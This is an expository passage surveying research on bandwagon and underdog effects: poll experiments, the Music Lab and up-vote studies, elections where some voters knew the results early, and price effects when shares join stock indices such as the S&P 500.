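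With about 600 people in each group and support at 21%, two groups must differ by roughly four points for the difference to be significant. The two Social Democratic articles reported poll results ten points apart, so the implied slope is about 0.4 points of support or more per point in the poll. That is surprisingly steep, three times the American average, and the figure for the Conservatives is similar. Perhaps the professor and the graph caused much of the effect, as the Dutch result suggests. The axis of the Social Democrats' graph did not start at zero, which makes any change look bigger, but the researchers kept it because newspapers do the same. Chance may also have inflated the estimate, since only a large estimate can be significant in a trial of this size. Dahlgaard and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose realism, they cannot separate the effect of the number from that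 of the coverage.

*The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021) reports the broadest set of trials and the smallest effect. It covers ten experiments in Argentina, Australia, Canada, England, New Zealand and the United States. Participants went through a simulated election campaign, in which some could look at a poll, and then voted. Across 22,121 people, having a poll raised the leading party's vote share by about one point, which is not distinguishable from zero. No single experiment showed a significant effect on the leader's vote, and in two of them, in Australia and Argentina, the estimate was slightly negative. Support for the third-placed party fell by about a point, a small but significant change.

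In these data, access to a poll raised the leader's vote by about four points among people who identified with no party, but had no effect among those who identified with one. In the five experiments that varied the size of the lead, a large lead added about three points and a small lead added about one. Given their margins of error, these two effects are too close to show that a larger lead has a larger effect.

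The estimates conflict less than they seem to. Most of these people already identified with a party, which strongly influences how people vote. Rothschild and Malhotra suspected this mattered and proposed primary elections, where all the candidates belong to the same party, as the best place to look for an effect. An average slope between 0 and 0.2 would fit most of the plain-number results, with higher values for people without a settled view. Hardmeier's (2008) meta-study, which Dahlgaard and colleagues cite, predates the experiments described here.

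### From a survey screen to a campaign

Random assignment establishes that the figure caused the difference between the groups, but the same figure may have less effect in a newspaper, partly because fewer people would pay attention to it. The Danish participants had to keep the article on screen for at least 30 seconds, and 89% of those who read one could later report what it was about. By contrast, *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Unkelbach, John and Vogel, 2022) cites a survey from the 2013 German election in which about 70% of people said, just before the vote, that they had paid attention to polls. If the other 30% are unaffected, a slope of 0.135 among readers would be about 0.09 across the electorate.

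Another difference would make the experiment understate the influence of polls. The Danes who read no article had presumably seen real polls of the same parties in the weeks before, so they were not at the unpublished level. The experiment compared one more poll with no further poll, and may have missed most of the influence that earlier polls had already had. The effect of repetition is harder to judge, because voters in a campaign see dozens of polls, which may reinforce each other or, when they disagree, cancel out.

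Participants may also guess what the researcher is looking for. Someone who states an opinion, reads that 80% of Americans support the policy and is then asked the same question again may change their answer to please the researcher. Dahlgaard and colleagues tried to hide their purpose by asking about every party, and Rothschild and Malhotra by putting other questions in between. Real stakes are a better safeguard. In *The bandwagon effect in an online voting experiment with real political organizations* (2021), Farjam had participants choose where real donations went. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were more likely to support organisations that a majority of the others supported. This makes it harder to dismiss the bandwagon effect as an attempt to please researchers, although the stakes are still lower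 than in choosing a government.

Showing people invented figures helps researchers isolate the influence of the figures themselves. In a real campaign, a candidate's poll numbers rise because people like her more, so her support and her published figure move together even if the polls influence no one. An invented figure doesn't depend on her actual support. The drawback is that some invented figures are unbelievable, and a reader who doesn't believe a figure has no reason to react to it. But people may be less suspicious than one would hope. In a series of 15 laboratory elections, voters knew they were seeing only the polls favorable to one party, and they still expected it to do about as well as those polls suggested.

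### Why people follow, and why some do the opposite

The oldest explanation of the bandwagon effect is conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a group even when its answer was plainly wrong. A poll exerts weaker pressure because the majority isn't in the room and the ballot is secret, but people may still enjoy being on the winning side. Others may come to like the expected winner in advance to avoid disappointment.

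Learning from others is a more respectable motive. Someone who knows little about trade treaties may reasonably suppose that if 80% of people favour them, they have some merit. Strategic voters, like those in New Zealand who wondered which small party would reach 5%, use polls to find out where their vote will count. Emotions may also matter. *How Anxiety and Enthusiasm Help Explain the Bandwagon Effect* (Stolwijk, Schuck and de Vreese, 2017) matched the poll coverage that 1,064 Germans had encountered during the 2013 campaign with their answers in two interviews. It found that polls affected votes partly by making people anxious or enthusiastic, and that how the media presented the polls mattered. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between heavy and light news readers could explain some of the effect.

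Of these motives, learning changes people's opinions, while conformity may change only what they say and strategy only how they vote. But if people all learned from the same poll, their later agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are partly repeating that poll.

Most of these experiments recorded only people's answers, but researchers can still study who switches. Lammers and colleagues questioned 1,007 Polish voters a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and again just after it. They measured each voter's need to belong, desire to be unique, strategic concerns and views on fairness, and gave a 16-question quiz on Polish politics. Supporters of the smaller parties who did well on the quiz were less likely to switch to one of the two leading parties, with the odds about 40% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. The need to belong made no detectable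 difference. People who cared about equality were more likely to switch from a leading party to a smaller one.

Polls may not have caused any of these switches, so Lammers and colleagues followed up with an imaginary election for the board of an organisation. Participants picked one of two candidates and then read that either 10% or 90% of the other voters agreed with them. Some also read that they had since forgotten a little about the election, and others that they had come to think it fair for both candidates to have a say. Among Americans whose candidate was behind, those who read about forgetting rated their likelihood of switching to the leader at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for those who read about fairness. Among Americans whose candidate was ahead, those who read about fairness were more likely to switch, with a rating of 3.6 compared with 2.4. A repeat in Europe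 found the same pattern, but the difference among people whose candidate was ahead was smaller and fell just short of significance.

Lammers and colleagues conclude that voters who join the bandwagon are mostly using a shortcut, assuming that the majority is probably right, while the underdog effect reflects real concern for the loser. The evidence for the shortcut is mixed. If voters were using it, well-informed people should react less to a poll and people who trust polls should react more, but Roy and colleagues found neither pattern. The imaginary election also provides only weak support, because the researchers more or less told participants which motive to have.

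The Polish data show how shifts in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in the totals. Before the election, 64.1% of participants intended to vote for one of the two leading parties. Of these, 14.4% moved to a smaller party, while 22.1% of the smaller parties' supporters moved to a leading one. More than one participant in six switched between the two groups, yet the leading parties' combined share fell by only 1.3 points, to 62.8%.

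An average slope can hide opposite reactions in the same way. Suppose 60% of voters have a slope of 0.2 and 40% have a slope of −0.3. The average is zero, so a poll moves every voter without changing the total. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that polls have no effect. To find the two reactions, she has to guess in advance who will react which way, for instance by dividing people according to the party they preferred at the start. She cannot sort them by how they reacted, because each person sees only one figure and people change their answers for other reasons too.

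How often this happens is unclear. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, an earlier article on the Danish experiment, reports no underdog effect for either party. Barnfield's doctoral thesis, *The Bandwagon Effect*, reports reactions in both directions. Americans who saw polls showing Joe Biden ahead in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him, while British voters who saw Labour gaining in the polls in 2017 became more likely to vote Labour. A lead may make supporters complacent, and a rise may make them hopeful. If so, the same voter could react negatively to a party's level of support and positively to its trend.

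### Passing the answers on

In all of these experiments, participants react to a figure, but no later participant sees how they reacted. Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, showed each group's answers to the next group in a Norwegian internet survey. They took the first 10 to 15 answers to a question and showed them to the next group as a pie chart. That group's answers became the chart for the group after it, and so on. In every round, a parallel control group answered without a chart. In total, 4,582 people took part in at least one of two such experiments.

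The first poll was deliberately small, so that it would probably be unrepresentative. On whether Norway should accept more Syrian refugees, the first chart showed 40% in favour. Among people who saw that chart, 52% were in favour, and among those who saw the next one, 61% were. The control groups, who saw no chart, answered much the same, and the difference was not significant in any round. Without them, the rise would have looked like a bandwagon effect. On compulsory measles vaccination, the first chart showed 93% in favour. People who saw the charts were slightly more favourable than the control groups throughout, but again not significantly.

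Arnesen and colleagues take this as a reason not to worry about polls. Their experiment is evidence against a cascade, in which each round pushes opinion further from where it began, but it provides little evidence about small slopes. Each round compared about 210 people who saw a chart with about as many who didn't, so a difference in agreement would have to reach nine or ten points to stand out from chance. If true support for the refugee proposal was 60%, a chart showing 40% would lower it by less than three points at the American slope of 0.135, and by less than half a point in the following round. Both effects would have been too small to detect, though at that slope the loop settles almost at once anyway.

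The vaccination question also left little room for a rise, since people who saw no chart already averaged 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The charts changed what people thought others believed, and those who revised that belief tended to shift their own view in the same direction. On both questions, the number choosing "neither agree nor disagree" was at least a quarter lower among people who saw a chart. Although the average barely moved, a developer learning from these people's answers would find the public more opinionated than if they had seen no poll.

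### Songs and up-votes

Popularity counts on websites constantly feed back into the choices they record, as each visitor's choice changes the number the next one sees. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website to observe this feedback repeatedly. The experiment, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, who could listen to any of them, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Each world started with all its counts at zero, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world.

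Unlike real markets and elections, the experiment had a direct measure of popularity without published counts, taken from the visitors who saw none. Compared with that baseline, the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict. The eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, but different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Both effects of the counts grew stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page.

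This result differs from that of the poll experiments but does not necessarily contradict it. Hardly any visitors would have already had a favorite among 48 unknown songs, so nearly all of them resembled the respondent who began at 50. The counts could also have influenced what visitors downloaded without changing their tastes. A visitor with time for five songs might start with the most downloaded, and she could only like songs she had heard.

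Someone who studied a single world could not notice any of this. The hit songs would have the most downloads, and people would have chosen them freely. Comparing that world with the other seven shows how much its ranking depended on who happened to visit first.

In a later experiment, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether a false popularity ranking could come true. They reversed the order, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular, and then let new downloads update the counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs climbed back toward their old positions. Visitors also downloaded less overall, probably because the counts led them to songs they didn't enjoy.

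*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a working news site where users vote comments up or down and see the resulting score. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one up-vote, one down-vote or no added vote, with fewer down-votes than up-votes. Music Lab's visitors knew they were on an unusual site with free music, but these users did not know about the experiment, so they could not have been trying to please the researchers. The design therefore avoids most of the objections to survey experiments while keeping random assignment.

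One false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. Later readers added to the lead instead of correcting it, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. The effect appeared on comments about politics, business and culture, but not on those about economics or general news.

A false down-vote had no such lasting effect. It drew some further down-votes but more up-votes from readers who apparently thought the score unfair, and the final scores ended about where they would have been without it. Bandwagon and underdog reactions cancelled out again, but only for negative scores. Random errors in a public rating would therefore not average out, because readers correct the errors that are too low and add to those that are too high. Anyone who learned from the final scores would overestimate how much people liked the comments.

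## Elections in which some voters knew the results

People whose survey answers shift by a few points might not change their votes in an election. Some elections provide better evidence because a time difference, a faulty fingerprint reader or a missed delivery leaves some people voting after the results are out. These people cast real votes, and no researcher has drawn their attention to a poll. But they were not chosen at random, so each estimate depends on comparing them with voters who did not know the results and would otherwise have voted the same way.

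### Staying at home when the result is known

Until 2005, France and its overseas territories all voted on a Sunday. French television announced the result at 8 p.m. Paris time, when it was about 9 a.m. in French Polynesia and 2 p.m. in the territories off the American continent. People in all these territories could still vote. The announced figures were usually within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. These western territories have about 1.5% of the electorate, so in most elections they could no longer change the outcome. In 2002, Jospin had resigned before people there voted. France amended its constitution the following year, and since 2005 these territories have voted on the Saturday, before the mainland.

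*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used this reform to estimate how much knowing the result had reduced turnout. Turnout rose all over France between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, so the rise in the western territories alone would overstate the effect. The paper therefore used difference-in-differences, subtracting the rise in the eastern territories, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland results came out.

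| Territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western (knew the result in 2002 only) | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Eastern (never knew the result) | 55% | 64% | +9 |
| Difference | | | 10 |

The paper's estimate is 11 points, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. If western turnout would have risen by the same 9 points without the reform, knowing the result had kept about one in nine registered voters there from voting.

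The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The simple comparison covers nine territories and has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% range is about 3 to 19 points. Morton and colleagues also analyzed all six presidential elections from 1981 to 2012, adding the mainland departments as comparisons. The estimate is then 6 points if all places share the same long-run trend and 9 to 11 if each department has its own. It reaches 18 in one version that gives larger departments more weight.

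Something else might have raised western turnout in 2007, and the reform itself also moved voting from Sunday to Saturday. As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison for parliamentary elections, in which people choose a local member and the mainland results don't decide who wins. They found an increase of 4 points, or a change between 0 and −2 points when they weighted territories by size, and none of these figures was statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the unweighted check has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily have missed another cause that raised turnout by several points.

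The Belgian and Swiss exit polls of 2017 had a much smaller effect. The 2022 draft of *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* put the fall in turnout at 3 to 4 points, but noted that turnout had followed a similar pattern in earlier elections. The version published in 2024 compares the change in turnout after the exit polls in the second round with the change in the first, then compares that difference with the same difference in 2022. This reduces the estimate to 1.1 points. The lower figure is more credible, partly because 2022 had the same two finalists, Macron and Marine Le Pen. Turnout fell more near the Belgian border, which suggests that the exit polls caused at least part of the fall. A small underdog effect may also have cut Macron's winning margin by up to a point.

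An effect of 1 point in 2017 is compatible with an effect of 11 points overseas. In 2017 the news came late in the day, after many people had voted, and it reached only those who looked at foreign media or heard from someone who had. Many voters already expected Macron to win. In the western territories, anyone with a television could learn the result before voting.

### Switching sides or staying away

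A fall in turnout can look like voters switching candidates. Suppose a polling place has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 400 would vote for Ana, 400 would vote for Bruno and 200 would not vote. They then hear that Ana is winning. If 100 of Bruno's supporters stay at home, Ana gets 400 of 700 votes, or 57%. If they all vote but 57 of them switch to Ana, she gets 457 of 800 votes, which is also 57%. Dividing her votes by the number of registered voters distinguishes the two cases, because her share stays at 40% in the first and rises to 45.7% in the second.

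Morton and colleagues looked for a bandwagon effect in the overseas territories but could not separate these two explanations. For each round of each election, they compared the leading candidate's margin on the mainland with the margin in the west. Before the reform, each extra point of mainland lead was associated with 1.2 more points of lead in the west, and after it, with 4 points less. They conclude that western voters had followed the mainland when they knew its result, and call this the best available evidence of a bandwagon effect.

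The evidence that exit polls influenced vote choice is much weaker than the evidence on turnout. Only four rounds took place after the reform, with mainland margins ranging from 1.5 to 6.1 points. The right led by 5 to 6 points in 2007, and the left by 1 to 3 points in 2012. In any territory that leaned left, the candidate leading on the mainland would do worse in 2007 than in 2012, so a larger mainland lead would go with a smaller local lead even if exit polls had no influence.

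Brazil's 2018 presidential election offers a better test of switching. New fingerprint readers caused long delays at some polling stations. The stations officially closed at 5 p.m. local time, but people already in the queue could still vote. When the authorities began releasing results at 7 p.m. Brasília time, 8,548 of about 454,000 voting machines were still open in the first round, and about a thousand in the second. Researchers compared these machines with the rest, adjusting for the length of the delay, fingerprint errors, time zone, turnout and the age, sex and schooling of the registered voters.

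In the first results, Jair Bolsonaro had 48.8%, just short of the majority he needed to win outright, Fernando Haddad had 26.1% and Ciro Gomes had 12.5%. At the late machines, Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher than the comparison predicted, Haddad's was 7.4 points lower and Gomes's was 2.0 points lower. Some of this difference could be strategic, since a Gomes supporter who disliked Haddad most might have voted for Bolsonaro to avoid a runoff.

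The second round rules out this explanation. When only two candidates remain, voting for the one you like less can only help him win. Yet Bolsonaro's share was 11.8 points higher at the late machines, and Haddad's was 12.1 points lower. Turnout probably doesn't explain much of the difference either. After closing time, people could leave the queue but not join it, and the shares of blank and spoiled ballots changed by less than a point.

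The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. The 12.1-point loss was 28% of Haddad's support at those machines, and the results could influence only people who voted after seven, two hours after the official closing time in much of the country. Even if all his supporters still waiting at seven deserted him, they must have made up more than a quarter of his voters to account for the loss. If only one in four deserted him, the results could explain a loss of at most 25% of his support, even at a machine where everyone voted after seven. The data don't record how many people voted that late.

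Differences between places may account for part of the estimate. The North and North-east, which are poorer and have younger and less educated voters, used the fingerprint system more and so had more delays. Two checks suggest that these places were not simply more favourable to Bolsonaro. In 2014 they had supported Haddad's party more than other places did. And at machines that closed late but before seven, Bolsonaro did slightly worse than expected, so waiting in a queue doesn't seem to have won him votes. But Bolsonaro had never run for president before, and the 2014 result can't show how far these places would have swung by 2018 without the news. Brazil is therefore decent evidence that some voters switched to the winner, but poor evidence of how many.

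### One more night to decide

In Peru's general election of April 2026, voting materials failed to reach 13 polling places in southern Lima. Their 55,261 registered voters had to vote on Monday instead of Sunday, after two exit polls and some official results had come out. Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026), in *Information and voting*, compared these 13 places with 39 that voted on Sunday. They chose the 39 from a pool of 351 so that the two groups matched closely on average in their 2021 votes, age, education and other characteristics. The table shows the exit polls and the estimated effects of voting on Monday, as a percentage of registered voters.

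| Candidate | Datum exit poll | Ipsos exit poll | Effect of Monday voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori | 16.5 | 16.6 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Rafael López Aliaga | 12.8 | 11.0 | +3.9 |
| Jorge Nieto | 11.6 | 10.7 | +11.2 |
| Ricardo Belmont | 10.5 | 11.8 | −2.8 |
| Roberto Sánchez | 10.0 | 12.1 | +1.2 |
| Alfonso López Chau | 8.6 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| Carlos Álvarez | 7.1 | 7.0 | −4.4 |
| All others | 22.9 | 23.7 | −9.9 |

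Blank and spoiled ballots also fell by 2.9 points. Together, these ballots and the candidates who lost support fell by 22.9 points. Abstention gained 5.8 of those points, and Nieto, López Aliaga, Sánchez and Fujimori gained the other 17.1. Belmont lost support even though he was close to second place.

Fewer people voted on Monday, so new voters are unlikely to have supplied these 17.1 points. Most of the points probably came from people who would otherwise have chosen someone else.

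The biggest gain went to Nieto, who was third in one exit poll and fifth in the other, while Fujimori led both and gained almost nothing, so this was not a rush to the front-runner. Only the second spot in the runoff was still open, and several candidates had a chance at it. Someone who preferred a minor candidate could switch to an acceptable one with a real chance. As Gallardo and colleagues point out, such a voter, like a tactical voter in New Zealand, has changed her choice without changing her preferences.

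Other things besides the exit polls changed overnight. Monday was a working day, and the authorities announced that affected voters would not pay the usual fine for abstaining. There were also reports that Belmont had not turned up to vote, and questions about his health. Gallardo and colleagues therefore attribute the shifts to delayed voting as a whole. With only 13 delayed places, some unrecorded local difference could also matter, though it would have to be large to explain Nieto's 11 points.

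### News that a vote is close

A known result can make voting seem pointless, while a close poll can make it seem more worthwhile. *Do Polls Affect Elections?* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) studied Swiss referendums using Geneva's records of how many ballots arrived each day. About 90% of voters there vote by post, and the last national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote, so the researchers could see, for 52 election days, how turnout changed within days of a poll.

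The measure of closeness was the trailing side's share in the poll, which averaged 38%. When a poll was one standard deviation closer, with the trailing side on roughly 45%, turnout among people who had not yet voted was about 0.4 percentage points higher on each of the next three days. Total turnout by election day was still higher after closer polls, so people were not merely posting their ballots sooner.

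The timing makes this the most convincing causal evidence from any of these elections. Voting rose only after the poll came out. If an exciting issue had caused both the close poll and the high turnout, more people should have been voting beforehand. Campaigns responded to close polls by advertising more in newspapers, but only from the third day, too late to explain the immediate rise in turnout.

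Regular national polls began in 1998, which allows a second test. Before then, people had to judge how close a vote was partly from those around them, which worked better in places that usually voted like the rest of the country. In those places, turnout was 1.7 percentage points higher when the national result was one standard deviation closer, compared with 0.7 points higher in less typical places. After the polls began, the difference was about 2.5 points in both kinds of place.

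Bursztyn and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that close polls help the trailing side because its supporters respond more. Where parties backing the trailing side were 20 points stronger, that side's share of the vote was 7.8 points higher when the poll was of average closeness, simply because more of its supporters lived there. When the poll was one standard deviation closer than average, the difference was about 9 points, so the closer poll added only about 1.3 points.

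Turnout is unlikely to explain even that. The closer poll raised turnout in those places by an extra 0.25 points, and if all the extra voters had backed the trailing side, its share would have risen by only about 0.3 points. Some people may have changed their minds, or some supporters of the leading side may have stayed at home. Close polls may also be more common on issues where people follow their parties, and party strength would then predict the local vote better whether or not anyone saw the poll. The simulations, in which different polls reverse several referendum results, depend on this less certain part of the research.

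A Danish referendum in June 2009 looks like a more dramatic case. Danes were voting on whether a first-born daughter should inherit the throne ahead of a younger brother. The change needed a majority and yes votes from at least 40% of eligible voters. That afternoon, TV2 published an exit poll forecasting 37.9%. Pollsters then reported a surge in turnout, and the final figure was 45.1%. The newspaper *Politiken* credited the exit poll with saving the reform.

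Andersen and Jensen (2010) explain in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout* why this conclusion doesn't follow. It assumes that without the exit poll people would have gone on voting as they had in the afternoon. But people who expect an exit poll may behave differently before it comes out. In the simplest version of their model, two people support a proposal and each would rather avoid the trouble of voting. If one vote is enough, each has a reason to wait and see whether the other votes. If the proposal needs both votes, each has a reason to vote early, because the other then knows that her own vote will decide the result.

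Some Danes who would otherwise have voted earlier in the day may therefore have waited for the exit poll before voting. Their waiting could even have lowered the forecast. Alternatively, the forecast may simply have been wrong. Denmark has no comparison group that could show which explanation is right, and Andersen and Jensen offer a theoretical model but do not estimate the exit poll's effect.

### Why these effects are not slopes

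The studies of the overseas territories, Brazil and Peru, like the one of France in 2017, compare people who could know the results with people who could not. They therefore measure the distance from the unpublished level, not the slope, so their effects can't be compared directly with the slope of 0.135 from the American survey experiment, even though several look much larger.

One can infer little about the slope from the Brazilian election, because nobody recorded what voters expected or how many of them voted after the results came out. The first results put Bolsonaro on 48.8%, and his share at the late machines rose by 5.7 points. If voters had expected him to get 40%, the news was a surprise of 8.8 points and the slope was about 0.65, whereas an expectation of 46% would make the slope about 2. If they had expected exactly 48.8%, the news was no surprise and no slope could explain the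 gain.

Voters in Martinique in 2002 heard an almost exact result that they had little chance of changing, whereas someone who reads a poll three weeks before an election can doubt it, and her vote may still matter. So the French effect probably overstates how much a poll would change turnout. It also reflects only one reaction, because the mainland had already voted and could not respond in turn, while a campaign poll can influence the next poll.

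The Swiss study compares different figures from ordinary polls, but a single slope fits its results badly. Raising the published share for a proposal from 38% to 45% increases turnout, while raising it from 55% to 62% reduces it. The underdog label is also confusing. If a trailing side gains votes when its published share rises, as Bursztyn and colleagues argue, then k is positive, the sign of a bandwagon effect, even though the losing side benefits.

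## Stock prices when a share joins an index

Elections in which some people vote after hearing the result are rare accidents, but companies join stock indices every year. Each time, thousands of other companies do not join and can serve as a comparison, and researchers have exact daily prices for all of them. Here, the unpublished level is the price a share would have had if its company had stayed out of the index. Joining the index affects the price mostly through index funds, whose rules require them to buy the shares in it.

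### Why index funds have to buy

A stock index summarises a market in one number. The S&P 500 adds up the market values of about 500 large American companies and divides the total by a number called the divisor. The index provider adjusts the divisor when the membership changes, so that swapping one company for another doesn't make the index jump. Aghaee (2023), in *The Flattening Demand Curves*, gives the formula for a company's weight:

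weight = (price × shares × float factor) / (the same product, added up over all members)

The float factor is the fraction of the company's shares that the public can trade. It excludes blocks that founders and other strategic owners hold.

An index fund holds each company in proportion to its weight in the index, so it owns the same fraction of every company's tradable shares. If the funds tracking an index together own 7% of each member's tradable shares, they must buy 7% of a new member's, whatever the price.

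After the funds have bought the shares, they mostly don't need to trade as the price changes. If the share price doubles, the company's weight in the index roughly doubles, but so does the value of the funds' holding. A price rise caused by joining the index therefore doesn't force the funds to buy more. This differs from the repeated polls in the earlier example, where each reaction fed into the next published figure. However, prices do affect which companies can join. Vijh and Wang (2022) report in *Negative returns on addition to the S&P 500 index* that a company needed a market value of at least $8.2 billion to join between February 2019 and June 2021.

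### Forced buyers and willing sellers

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, all tradable, priced at $50. It joins an index, and the funds need 7 million of them. The effect on the price depends on what it takes to make the present owners sell. Suppose they will sell another 1% of the shares each time the price rises by 0.4%. To get 7%, the funds must push the price up by 2.8%, to $51.40. In general,

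price change = (percentage of the shares bought) / elasticity

Here elasticity, ignoring its sign, is the percentage of their shares that owners sell when the price rises by 1%. In the example it is 2.5. If it were 1, the price would rise by 7%.

The efficient markets hypothesis implies that the price should hardly move. On this view, a share is worth the money its owners can expect from it, discounted for risk. An owner offered slightly more than that would sell and buy something similar, so the elasticity would be very large.

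Cooper and Woglom argue in *The S&P 500 Effect* that purchases by index funds make a share's price more volatile. The funds rarely sell, which leaves fewer shares for everyone else to trade, so later buying and selling moves the price more. Investors who dislike risk will pay less for a more volatile share, so part of the initial rise should disappear even if the company's prospects haven't changed.

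### How to measure an abnormal return

Economists estimate the effect with an event study. They subtract the market's return over the days around an event from the share's return over the same days. If a share rises from $50 to $53 while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 5%. The market's return is an estimate of what the share would have returned without the event. This estimate is poor for one company, because the company may have announced a new product that week, but the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out when averaged across hundreds of companies.

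Researchers have to choose which days to include. Before October 1989, S&P announced changes and made them on the same day. It now gives several days' notice, so traders can buy before index funds do. In the working version of *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Greenwood and Sammon (2022) therefore measure the price change from just before the announcement to one trading day after the change takes effect. Additions took effect an average of 4.8 days after they were announced. A longer window would capture slower reactions and later reversals, but it would also capture the effects of more unrelated news.

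The estimated index effect also depends on what the stock's return is compared with. Companies usually join an index after their shares have done well, and the additions that Vijh and Wang studied had already beaten the market by 33% on average. A researcher who assumed that trend would continue would set the expected return too high and underestimate the index effect, so Vijh and Wang subtract only the market's return.

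### Lasting demand, brief pressure or good news

In 1986, two papers, one by Andrei Shleifer and the other by Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel, showed that shares joining the S&P 500 earned abnormal returns of about 3% around the announcement. Shleifer argued that shares lack perfect substitutes, so owners want a higher price to sell them, and the rise should last as long as index funds hold the shares. Harris and Gurel thought the rush to buy raised the price only briefly.

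A third possibility is that joining the index is good news about the company. S&P says it does not judge a company's future performance, but a committee chooses the companies, and investors may suppose that its members know something they don't. The committee also tries to avoid frequent changes, so it has a reason to pick companies that look likely to last. Aghaee describes research by Denis and colleagues (2003) in which analysts raised their earnings forecasts after a company joined and then made smaller errors. Others suggest that joining makes more investors aware of the company. This would explain why additions might have a more lasting effect than deletions, since investors who have heard of a company don't forget it when it leaves.

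Later price movements help to separate these explanations. If the effect is only brief pressure, the price should fall all the way back. According to Greenwood and Sammon's working version, the average abnormal return in the early 1990s peaked at 7.5% six days after the announcement, fell to 6% by the fifteenth trading day and stayed near 6% for the next 85 trading days. In the 2000s, it peaked at 4.1% and had fallen to 2% by the twenty-ninth day. About a fifth of the rise was temporary in the first period and about half in the second.

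Cooper and Woglom studied 303 additions from 1978 to 1998 and found a larger reversal. In the last years of their sample, the rise in volatility appeared to undo almost all of the initial gain. A share's return over two or three months reflects so much unrelated news that a disagreement of this size isn't surprising. Even a price rise that clearly lasted could come from either lasting demand or good news.

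### Isolating the demand

To separate the effects of demand on share prices from those of news, economists have looked for funds that must trade a company's shares for reasons unrelated to its prospects. *Regression Discontinuity and the Price Effects of Stock Market Indexing* (Chang, Hong and Liskovich, 2015) uses the boundary between the Russell 1000, which contains the 1,000 largest American companies, and the Russell 2000, which contains the next 2,000. A tiny difference in market value decides which index a company near the boundary joins.

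Index funds need more of a company's shares if it lands in the lower index than if it lands in the upper one. As an invented example, suppose the upper index is worth $20 trillion, with $1 trillion in funds tracking it, and the lower one is worth $2 trillion, with $200 billion tracking it. A $3 billion company makes up 0.015% of the upper index, so the funds there hold $150 million of it. In the lower index it makes up 0.15%, and the funds hold $300 million. The holding doubles because the company's weight is ten times larger in the lower index, while the money tracking that index is only five times smaller.

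According to Vijh and Wang, Chang and colleagues found that shares in companies that dropped just below the boundary into the Russell 2000 outperformed those in companies that narrowly stayed above it by 5.0% over the following month. Shares in companies that rose just above the boundary did 5.4% worse than those in companies that narrowly missed. This is strong evidence that demand moves prices, because investors who treated the change of index as news about the company would see a drop into the Russell 2000 as bad news and a rise out of it as good news. But the evidence comes from middle-sized companies near one boundary, and joining the S&P 500 may also signal good news about a company.

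Aghaee looked at the companies already in the S&P 500. When a large company replaces a small one, the weights of all the others shrink slightly, so index funds sell a little of each. When the company leaving is larger, they buy a little. These trades are unrelated to the prospects of the companies that stayed. Aghaee estimates that buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 0.4%, the figure in the example above. Where the weights changed most, the abnormal returns were only about 0.04% in either direction.

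Aghaee concludes from this that demand alone can account for the average index effect. That conclusion applies a response measured on tiny trades to purchases of several percent of a company. It also rests on fewer independent cases than there are companies, because one index change shifts all the other weights in the same direction. If a price rises 0.4% for each 1% of the company bought, index funds would have had to buy 18.5% of a company to raise its price by 7.4%, the average rise in the 1990s, and they bought far less. Aghaee answers that prices used to respond more strongly and that most of the measured response comes from the earlier years. That could well be right, but news may also have contributed.

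### The effect fades as index funds grow

The published version of *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) found that the effect has almost vanished. If the elasticity had stayed the same, the growth of index funds should have made it much larger. The average abnormal return on joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% over the past decade. Companies that left the index had large negative returns in the 1990s but an average return of only 0.1% between 2010 and 2020. Other families of indices showed a similar decline.

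The 2022 working version gives slightly different figures, but it covers every decade:

| Period | Average effect of joining | Average effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | +7.6% | −16.6% |
| 2000s | +5.2% | −12.3% |
| 2010–2020 | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Neither figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. Yet over roughly the last thirty of these years, the mutual funds and exchange-traded funds tracking the index went from buying almost none of a new member's shares to buying more than 6% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because these data omit pension funds and endowments that also track the index. In a talk published by State Street (2023), one of the paper's two authors said that, given an effect of 7% in the 1990s, one might have expected 30% or 40% today. It is also puzzling that, among individual additions, the shares that the funds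 bought more heavily didn't rise more.

### Where the effect went

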